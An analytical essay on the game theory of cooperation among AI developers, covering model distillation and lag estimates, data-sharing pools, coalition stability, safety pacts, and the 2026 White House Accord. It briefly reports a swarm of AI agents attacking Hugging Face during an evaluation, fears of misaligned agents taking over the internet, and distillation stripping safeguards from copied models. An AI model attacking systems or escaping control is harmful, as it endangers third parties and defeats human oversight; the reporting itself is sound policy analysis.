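The lag between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and proprietary ones gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a public proprietary model first reached the open model's current score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

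Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

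None of these lags measures L directly, because each reflects the followers' own research as well as anything they copied. The lags also cover only public models, and the leading labs may have stronger private ones. Kimi's lead over Ergo could mean that distillation helped Moonshot, but it could equally mean that Moonshot had better engineers or put more effort into open models.

### The Frontier Model Forum as a pool

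The leading American developers have responded by pooling information, though they remain rivals in almost everything else. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

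This pool has good prospects by the standards of the three-lab model. A company that quits keeps the warnings it has already received, but they soon go out of date as distillers change accounts and methods, so leakage is worth little. Additional members are also more useful than in most pools. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that campaigns spread across several providers to avoid detection. Comparing activity across providers can reveal a campaign that would look harmless to any one company. Members also give away little about their own models when they warn a competitor about a suspicious customer.

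Members might contribute too little when they have to act on the warnings. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on Anthropic's defences, points out that distillers are paying customers. Anthropic said that it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic, and warned that distillers could move to less protected models. A company with poor defences would then collect the fees that its competitors had turned down, while distillers extracted from its model much of the capability those competitors were trying to protect. To prevent this, the members would have to agree on a minimum level of defence, just as the firms in Kamien, Muller and Zang's model have to agree on research budgets.

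A pool formed to prevent leakage harms outsiders that depend on copying and helps companies already at the frontier keep their lead. China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. Whether or not that is the motive, such a pool is more likely to entrench its members than one that shares research.

### Limiting what members can keep

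A pool can let its members use a model without giving them the weights, much as Song and colleagues' exchanges keep each member's records private. Such access should bring L well below 1, but distillation keeps it above zero. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent.

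They may not have cut the copied capability by as much, since a small amount of well-chosen data can be useful. AsiaOne reports that one team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a training set from about 5,000 answers by an OpenAI model. A pool would also find it harder to stop its own members than to stop outsiders, because members need no fraudulent accounts and the pool exists to let them use the shared model heavily.

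Sharing in stages makes leaving early less profitable. Suppose L is ½ and the three labs share half of their knowledge now and half later. A lab that leaves after the first stage has a capability of 1.5 and makes 2.25, so it prefers to wait for the 3 it would make by staying. After the second stage it can make 4 by leaving, and the pool breaks up. Staging therefore only postpones the breakup, unless the labs always have more to share.

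AI development usually continues after a member leaves a pool, and what the member takes with it loses value quickly. On Raschka's figures, a lab that left at the start of September 2026 with a copy of the best public model would have had little advantage by early November over anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such a lab does well only if it can keep improving the copy by itself. A member that is weak at research therefore has much more to lose by leaving than the one-period model implies, whereas a strong one may leave as soon as its partners have little new to teach it.

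Contracts can make up the rest by penalising members that leave. When L is ½, a lone leaver makes 4 instead of 3, so a penalty of 1 is enough to keep it in. If it can copy everything, the penalty has to be 6, twice its share of the pool. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, noted that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. AsiaOne reported that when American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July 2026, the regulators said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A contract is also easier to write for weights, which a leaver can hand back or delete, than for what its engineers have learned.

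### Leakage and the leader's advantage

Leakage makes pools harder to hold together, but it also shortens the lead of any pool or single developer. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on a composite of four tests and found that DeepSeek V3 had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. If followers can keep catching up this quickly, a developer that refuses to pool will not stay far ahead for long, and several powers are likely to have advanced AI even if no coalition between them lasts.

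Developers that only copy would still lag behind those they copy. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on copying could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for a stronger company's next breakthrough. A model's safeguards also don't necessarily spread with its abilities. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to retain protections against uses such as making biological weapons. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but a developer can copy a skill without adding restrictions on its use.

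Chips spread much less easily than capabilities. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. A developer or bloc that controls most of the chips could therefore stay ahead even while its models leak.

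## Winner-take-all competition and relative payoffs

A lead in chips matters most when a developer's income depends on being ahead of its rivals. Payoffs are then relative, which means they depend on how a player compares with the others rather than on its absolute performance. If three labs all halve their models' error rates, and every customer buys the most accurate model, the labs are still competing for the same customers. A pool can then gain only by taking value from outsiders, so a pool that includes every player gains nothing.

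### Why a fixed total has no stable division

The extreme case is a constant-sum game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Whatever a coalition S wins, everyone else loses, so v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N) for every S. Coalitions matter if the amounts each player could secure alone, against all the others combined, add up to less than the total, or Σ v({i}) < v(N).

The core of any such game is empty. A division in the core would have to give each player i at least v({i}), or i would leave. It would also have to give the other players together at least v(N∖{i}), or they would leave, and in a constant-sum game this equals v(N) − v({i}). That leaves at most v({i}) for player i, so i gets exactly v({i}). The same is true of every player, so the shares add up to Σ v({i}), which is less than v(N). But a division in the core must hand out all of v(N), so none exists.

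Coalitions can matter only if there are at least three players. With two, v({1}) + v({2}) equals v(N), so two labs racing for one fixed prize gain nothing by pooling. The proof also relies on side payments, because it assumes a group worth more than its members' current shares combined can divide the difference so that every member gains.

### Three labs and one prize

Suppose that labs A, B and C are equally strong and compete for a prize of 1. A lab alone gets nothing, but any two labs, or all three, can win the prize by pooling their resources.

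Labs A and B pool their resources and take ½ each. C gets nothing, so it offers B 0.6 and keeps 0.4. That leaves A with nothing, so A offers C an even split, which is better for C than 0.4. Two labs again have ½ each, but now B is left out and can make the next offer. Including all three labs doesn't end the cycle, because any two labs with ⅓ each can leave and take ½ each.

C will accept almost nothing, so it can offer B nearly the whole prize to abandon its deal with A. Only a penalty of ½, as large as B's entire share, would be sure to keep B from leaving.

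The cycle can stop if all three labs together create value that no pair can. Suppose a winning pair is worth 1 and the full pool is worth 1 + g. For three identical labs, a stable division exists exactly when a pair is worth no more than two thirds of the full pool, so g must be at least ½. At g = ½, the only stable division gives each lab ½, which is what it would get from an equal split in a winning pair.

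If n is odd and any majority of the n labs can win the prize, g must be at least (n − 1)/(n + 1). This minimum is two thirds of the prize for five labs and rises toward the whole prize as n increases.

Losers usually keep some of the prize, which makes coalitions easier to keep stable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* describes a race between two developers by the follower's share of the value, which falls to zero in the winner-take-all limit. In the three-lab game, if an excluded lab keeps a share f of the prize and the pair gets 1 − f, the joint gain needed to keep all three labs together falls to ½ − 1.5f. If f is 0.2, a gain of 0.2 is enough.

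Without any joint gain, however, the core is empty for every f below ⅓. The theorem depends on the total being fixed, so a market can be far from winner-take-all and still have no stable division. A race can also be winner-take-all without having a fixed total.

### Is AI a race for a fixed prize?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave an early formal statement of the winner-take-all view in *Racing to the Precipice*. They assumed that the first AI would be so powerful that each team would want to finish first, even at the expense of safety. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the same model suits any technology whose first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits.

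In the model, n teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability, a random number between 0 and μ, minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 in a disaster. The parameter e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how relative the payoffs are. At e = 0, a rival's success is as good for a team as its own, and at e = 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

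When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams and 50% with two. Only the product of e and n matters here, so halving the enmity makes the race as much safer as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues accordingly recommend encouraging teams to merge. (They found an exception: if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters enough, extra teams reduce the danger.)

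The model leaves out the decision to merge, but its payoffs show what the teams would gain. Take three teams with μ and e at 1, and assume that a merged team races exactly as a single team would:

| Teams racing | Chance of success | Each merged member expects | Each separate team expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate | ⅓ | – | 0.11 |
| Two merged, one separate | ½ | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| All merged | 1 | 0.33 | – |

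When two teams merge, the outsider gains far more than they do, but a merger of all three teams is still stable. A team that left it would see its payoff fall from 0.33 to 0.25, and two that left together would share 0.25. The winner takes the whole prize, but the total payoff isn't fixed because a disaster destroys the prize. If the chance of disaster in a two-team race were below a third, a team could gain by leaving while the other two stayed merged.

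So far, the commercial evidence is against a winner-take-all market. Several developers sell competing models, and open-weight models follow only months behind. New uses for AI also enlarge the market that developers share. Military advantage, however, is relative almost by definition, and states may care about it more than about revenue. Today's short lag is also weak evidence about a later stage in which AI does most AI research, when a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. It seems reasonable to treat today's market as having a substantial joint gain, but to be much less sure of one in a race between states for a decisive lead.

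The AI developers with the most to gain from pooling data may be the ones that compete hardest. Tang and colleagues point out that firms serving the same customers are solving nearly the same prediction problem, so each firm's data is especially useful to the others. By contrast, steelmakers that serve the same customers would gain little by sharing inputs, because two firms can't use the same ore.

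### When competitors exchange data

In the data exchanges that Tang and colleagues study, each firm decides what fraction of its data to share with each other firm. More data never makes a firm's predictions less accurate. The firms' market shares always add up to 1, so the constant-sum theorem might seem to rule out a stable exchange.

Yet Tang and colleagues prove that one always exists if all customers go to the most accurate firm and firms tied for first place split the market equally. The result holds for any continuous accuracy functions that never fall as data is added.

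The proof starts from the fact that every member of a breakaway group must tie for first place, since any other firm gets nothing. Among the groups whose members can all tie for first while the outsiders share everything with one another, the proof selects the one that gives each member the largest market share. If several groups offer that share, it selects the largest. Members of the selected group already have the best share any group could offer them, so none of them will join a breakaway. A breakaway made up only of outsiders would have to match the selected group's accuracy. If it could, the two groups combined would form a larger group with at least as large a share for each member, and that group would have been selected instead.

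When ten identical firms compete and each firm's accuracy equals the amount of data it receives, six of them share data with one another and each take a sixth of the market. The other four get nothing. Five firms would not be enough, because the remaining five could match them.

Stability can fail if less accurate firms also keep some customers. For three or more identical firms whose market shares are proportional to their accuracy raised to some power, Tang and colleagues find that full exchange comes closest to stability. When there are many firms, a breakaway group can multiply all its members' shares by at most about 1.207 if market share is proportional to accuracy, or 1.333 if it is proportional to accuracy squared. A moderate cost of leaving could therefore hold a large exchange together.

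For three firms, the factor is 1.5, because two firms that leave together increase their market shares from ⅓ each to ½ each. The factor is this high partly because the calculation ignores a firm's own data, so a firm with no partners has no accuracy and no customers. If each firm's own data counted as much as a partner's, and market share were proportional to accuracy, the two leavers would get ⅖ each and the factor would be 1.2.

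Tang and colleagues construct a stable arrangement for the case where every coalition must split its revenue equally. They pick the group with the highest revenue per member, then repeat this among the remaining firms. In any later breakaway, a member whose original group was picked earliest would not earn more by leaving, because the other members were all still available when that group was picked.

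But this doesn't bring everyone into one pool. With ten identical firms and market share proportional to accuracy, seven firms form one group and get 12.5% of the market each, while the other three form another and get about 4.2% each. The equal-split rule also has to bind any group that breaks away. A pool can write the rule into its own contract, but only a regulator or an industry-wide custom could impose it on a rival pool.

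Tang and colleagues also tested a quick method for finding a stable exchange when all customers choose the most accurate firm. It starts with all the firms, removes the least accurate one at each step, and keeps the smallest group that can still beat any group of the firms outside it. They simulated markets of 12 to 30 firms, each holding part of a Californian housing dataset of 20,640 records, and the method always finished within 0.015 seconds. With 12 firms, it found a stable exchange in all 30 trials based on the housing data and in 89% of 200 trials with random values. A stable exchange always exists in this kind of market, so the search failed in the other 11%. They did not test whether real firms would settle on such an exchange.

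### What an excluded lab can offer

With three identical firms and customers who all choose the most accurate one, the data exchange has the same payoffs as the three-lab prize. Only one of the two games has a stable outcome, because the excluded player can make different offers in each.

Suppose that A and B exchange all their data and have half the market each. C can offer A a full exchange, but A and C would then tie for first place and A would still get ½. If C asks for less data in return, A alone becomes the most accurate and takes the whole market, which leaves C with nothing. C therefore cannot give A 0.6 of the market and keep 0.4. If C could pay A in cash, even a tiny payment would break up A and B, since A is otherwise indifferent between B and C, and the cycle of counter-offers would begin.

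When less accurate firms keep some customers, C can offer data instead of cash by giving more data than it asks for in return, unless an equal split of revenue prevents this.

AI developers can make side payments, so their position seems closer to free bargaining, in which an outsider can always make a better offer to some member of an exclusive pool. A small exclusive pool is more likely to last when its members' shares are fixed, as when a consortium gives all members equal rights or operators decide in advance how their AI agents will divide a reward. A pool formed to win a fixed prize can therefore be unstable or entrenched, depending on whether outsiders can bid for its members.

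### Allies that must still divide the prize

Two labs might also pool resources without agreeing on how to divide what they win. They could train a model together to beat a third lab and then compete to sell products based on it. *Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2002) studies such temporary alliances. Three players compete for a prize, each choosing how much effort to put in. Two of them can ally against the third, but if they win, they must then compete with each other for the prize.

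Esteban and Sákovics found no distribution of strength among the players at which both potential allies wanted the alliance. When all three are equally strong and compete separately, each wins a third of the time and expects a payoff of 0.222 after subtracting the cost of its effort. If two of them ally, beating the third player is worth only 0.375 to each ally instead of the full prize of 1, because they must then fight each other. Each ally is also tempted to put in less effort because it benefits from the other's. The chance that one of the two wins the prize falls from two thirds to 46%. Each ally's payoff drops to 0.151, while the outsider's rises to about 0.41.

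Even if allies partly value each other's success, an alliance still leaves them worse off when the contestants are equally strong, unless the allies' interests coincide completely. An agreement on how to divide the prize can help. In earlier work, Esteban and Sákovics found that alliances may form if the allies can share the prize without a second fight, at least when the outsider is much weaker than the two of them together. Merging two labs into one company settles the division in a way that a joint training run does not.

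Economists call this result the alliance formation puzzle because real alliances are common. In *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, Konrad and Kovenock (2009) try to explain it by limits on what each player can spend. Such limits could matter in AI, because a lab that would use every chip it can get, with or without an ally, has less reason to hold back after joining an alliance.

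Sharing technology may also hold an alliance together. *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (Dollinger, 2024) models allies who combine their efforts and split the prize equally if they win. Players can also form technology partnerships, which lower each member's cost of effort more as membership grows. No alliance is stable without these partnerships, but an alliance of all the players can last if they can exclude anyone who leaves it from an all-player technology partnership.

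The threat of exclusion works only on players that contribute. If the marginal cost of effort is constant, only the most efficient members of an alliance make any effort, and the rest lose little by being shut out of the technology. If the marginal cost rises with effort, free riding is less extreme and the threat is enough. Dollinger assumes that excluded players lose the benefit of the shared technology, so leakage would weaken the threat.

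## Who joins a safety pact

In an alliance formed to win a prize, each member is tempted to leave the effort to the others. A safety pact has this problem with outsiders too, because they benefit from its members' restraint. A lab deciding whether to sign compares what it would get as a member with what it would get if the others slowed down without it. (Whether members then keep their promises is a separate problem.)

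### Internal and external stability

The usual test of a coalition's stability comes from research on cartels. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues studied a market in which a cartel sets the price and the other firms follow it. They called a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining.

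Economists later applied the test to environmental treaties, which also benefit countries that don't sign. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable treaties tend to be small, though committed members can sometimes enlarge them by paying others to join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that a treaty can keep many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

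The test checks one departure at a time, with the remaining members staying together, as under the delta assumption. It does not cover groups that leave together, so a pact that passes may still have a blocking coalition.

### Why the pact stops at three

Suppose that n identical labs each choose an amount of restraint, q, such as weeks of extra testing. Each unit benefits every lab by b, because it makes a disaster less likely. Supplying q units costs a lab c·q²/2, so each further week costs more than the last. Lab i gets

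b(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) − c·qᵢ²/2.

A lab acting alone adds restraint until another unit would cost it more than b, which happens at q = b/c. The k members of a pact maximise their joint payoff. They count the benefit to all k of them, so each supplies kb/c. In units of b²/c, the payoffs are:

- for a member, k²/2 + n − k;
- for an outsider, k² + n − k − ½.

A lab that leaves a pact of k members becomes an outsider to a pact of k − 1. Its gain from staying is therefore a member's payoff at k minus an outsider's payoff at k − 1, which simplifies to −½(k − 1)(k − 3). The gain is positive for two members, zero for three and negative for more than three, so the largest stable pact has three members, however many labs there are.

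With five labs, the payoffs are:

| Labs in the pact | Each member | Each outsider | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Two | 5 | 6.5 | 29.5 |
| Three | 6.5 | 10.5 | 40.5 |
| Four | 9 | 16.5 | 52.5 |
| Five | 12.5 | – | 62.5 |

If all five labs have joined, one that leaves raises its own payoff from 12.5 to 16.5. The other four cut their restraint from 5 units each to 4 but keep the pact, because they get 9 each with it and would get only 4.5 each without it. One of those four can then raise its payoff from 9 to 10.5 by leaving the other three in the pact.

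In a pact of three labs, a member gets 6.5 whether it stays or leaves. The pact raises the total payoff by 18, which is 45% of the 40 that all five labs could gain together. If signing lowers a lab's payoff even slightly, the third lab stays out too, and a pact of two achieves only 17.5% of that gain.

Under the gamma assumption, if one member leaves, the other four break up. The leaver's payoff would fall from 12.5 to 4.5, so all five would stay. However, the other four would also hurt themselves by breaking up.

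### What carries over to AI

The model's results are more favorable for AI than for climate policy because there are few frontier developers. A three-member pact secures 67% of the possible gain when there are four labs, but 12% when there are ten and about 0.1% when there are a hundred.

But AI labs are not identical. Suppose some benefit more from restraint than others, perhaps because they worry more about disasters or have more to lose from them. In a pact of three, a lab stays only if its benefit is at least the average of the other two labs' benefits. All three can meet that condition only if their benefits are equal, so if the benefits differ at all, the lab that benefits least leaves. A pact of two survives as long as the lab that benefits less gets at least 71% of the other's benefit.

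Side payments would solve this problem and could turn inequality into an advantage. If one lab benefited seven times as much from restraint as each of the other four, it would gain enough from the full pact to pay them all to stay. But a company that pays its competitors to slow down would run into antitrust law, so a government may be a more plausible source of the money.

Relative payoffs make restraint less attractive to a lab. Suppose that for each unit of restraint, a lab also loses customers worth b, who split equally among its four rivals. The stable pact still has three members, but each now supplies 2.5 units instead of 3, and the two outsiders supply none instead of 1 each. Total restraint falls from 11 units to 7.5. Without a pact, no lab supplies any restraint.

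Rivals abroad limit how much members can slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate. He accepts that they can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Beyond that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and threaten national security. By Raschka's measure, the lead in public models was only about three months in early December, so a single delay could use it up. Members would then need a new lead before they could slow down again.

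### Clauses, penalties and modest terms

A pact can require a minimum number of signatures before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances needed eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of consumption. If a five-lab pact needed all five signatures, each lab would be choosing between 12.5 with the pact and 4.5 without it, so all of them would sign.

If one lab refuses to join, the other four would get 9 each by going ahead without it and 4.5 each by abandoning the pact. They therefore have good reason to lower the clause's requirement, and a lab that foresees this can stay out and get 16.5. The clause works only if the other labs can't easily rewrite it.

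A pact can also penalize outsiders. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed that countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stay outside. In its simulations, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable without penalties, whereas small tariffs could bring in most of the world. Higher carbon prices were harder to sustain. In the five-lab model, a penalty of 1.5 is enough to bring in a fourth lab, and a penalty of 4 is needed to keep all five, in which case no lab incurs it.

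An AI club could penalize outsiders by withholding chips, cloud computing or access to its markets. Members have to be willing to lose those sales, and outsiders may retaliate. The penalty also has to end when an outsider joins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls in place. This may protect the American lead, but the controls give China no reason to join, because they would still apply if it did.

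Members can also ask less of each other. Finus and Maus (2008) showed in *Modesty May Pay!* that less ambitious treaties can attract enough extra members to achieve more overall. In the five-lab model, if members always supply 65% of the restraint that would maximise their joint payoff, a lab in the full pact gets 10.97 by staying and 10.9 by leaving. All five therefore stay and secure 81% of the possible gain instead of 45%. The terms must still require something that labs would not do on their own.

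### When everyone knows where the danger starts

So far we have assumed that each unit of restraint reduces the danger by the same amount. If disaster instead happens only when the labs cross a certain threshold, and everyone knows where it is, a lab has a strong reason to hold back when its restraint is needed to stay below the threshold. The labs then have a coordination problem, in which each will hold back if it expects the others to do the same.

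*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with students in groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them in a common fund. Every chip in the fund paid €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Students could first announce non-binding targets and pledges.

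When the players knew the threshold, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who expected the other nine to contribute their shares was much better off contributing too than losing €15. Most groups reached the threshold. Making the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, did little to reduce their success.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the contributor, or €0.20 with the payment from the fund, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the whole group, so the students again faced the same problem as the five labs, where each did better by not contributing even though the group would gain if they did.

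*Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) reports a second experiment, in which Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Behaviour differed sharply on either side of a dividing line. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is worth contributing only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, roughly a tenth of the target.

AI developers' estimates are nowhere near that precise. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The longer estimate is twice the shorter one, just as 200 chips is twice 100, and others in the field would dispute both figures. Research that locates the danger more exactly may do more to get labs to join than research showing that the danger is worse than people thought.

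### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They pointed out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such tools before the government gets involved. The statement didn't set a limit on pace or commit any company to anything.

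Amodei published his own plan on September 12. He had two main reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
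3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which lets outsiders check on a slowdown but doesn't slow anyone down.

Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would bring in evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). None of the endorsements included a limit on pace.

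A lab that refuses to slow down first may still sincerely want a general slowdown. In the five-lab model, every lab would be much better off in a full pact, yet each would still leave it. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know that this was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. Refusing wouldn't prove that, but endorsing a slowdown is also weak evidence of sincerity, because a lab gives up almost nothing by doing so.

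Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. If every lab slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. A slowdown can therefore benefit the leader, even if it proposes one for good reasons, while a lab that is catching up gives up its chance to overtake. This inequality also makes a broad pact harder to form.

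### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

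- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but they did not agree to slow down. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Each company therefore decides for itself whether to show restraint, whereas the labs in the five-lab model decide jointly.

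Zuckerberg drafted the accord, which has no penalties and no timeline, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He told reporters he wanted an accord the whole industry could agree to. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Free riding is a poor explanation for their absence, because the signatories had promised little restraint that non-signatories could benefit from. No Chinese developer signed either.

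The agreement has six signatories, twice as many as the model allows. Barrett's result on treaties explains why. An agreement can keep many members if it requires little more than they would do anyway, and a company that already tests its models and employs outside evaluators gives up very little by signing this one. It requires much less than even the modest pact in the five-lab model, whose members supplied over three times as much restraint as they would have alone.

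Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start". The text leaves room for future laws. NVIDIA, which signed it, is the company that could most easily make a club work, because it supplies chips to developers inside and outside the accord. But nothing in the text makes access to those chips depend on joining.

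### What has happened since

Governments and campaigners took some of the next steps. Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In September, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

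Anthropic set the first actual limits. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic would also delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

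Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's first plan to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After Amodei's second essay, he changed the reduced speed in the comparison from 50 km/h to 85.

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is about what the model predicts. A lab in a pact of five supplies five times as much restraint as a lab acting alone, and five times 14 days is 70. The match is surely a coincidence, but Amodei's two figures follow the same logic as the model, since he is willing to wait a short time alone and much longer if his competitors have to wait too.

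A law would bind American labs whether or not they wanted to join, but it could not bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues, though, that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". If he is right, both countries might accept a modest speed limit even though neither would accept a strict one.

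## Whether members keep to a safety pact

A lab or state can sign a pact that limits the speed of AI development and then break it in secret. In the five-lab model, a lab that keeps to the full pact gets a payoff of 12.5. A lab that leaves openly gets 16.5, because the other four then reduce their restraint. A lab that stays in and secretly cheats gets 20.5, because the others still supply 5 units of restraint each while it supplies only the 1 unit it would choose on its own.

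If the others find out and give up the pact, every lab falls to 4.5. Cheating therefore brings a gain of 8 in each month that it stays hidden and a loss of 8 in each month afterwards. Suppose that a payoff one month from now is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff today, and that the others take L months to find out. Honesty pays if

20.5(1 − δᴸ) + 4.5δᴸ ≤ 12.5,

which simplifies to δᴸ ≥ ½. A lab that discounts the future by 2% a month would keep to the pact even if it could hide its cheating for 34 months. A lab that discounts by 10% a month, perhaps because it expects the race to be over soon, would cheat if it could hide for seven.

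### Racing and pacing

This calculation assumes that the advantage from cheating ends when the other members respond. But capabilities accumulate, so a lab that has secretly pulled ahead keeps its lead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms in this position.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk can grow as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate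 α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two level firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, and the leader decides when to slow down and let it catch up.

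Let λ be the danger from racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as an equivalent constant rate. For strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

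The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. The upper limit is higher because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not the firm slows down.

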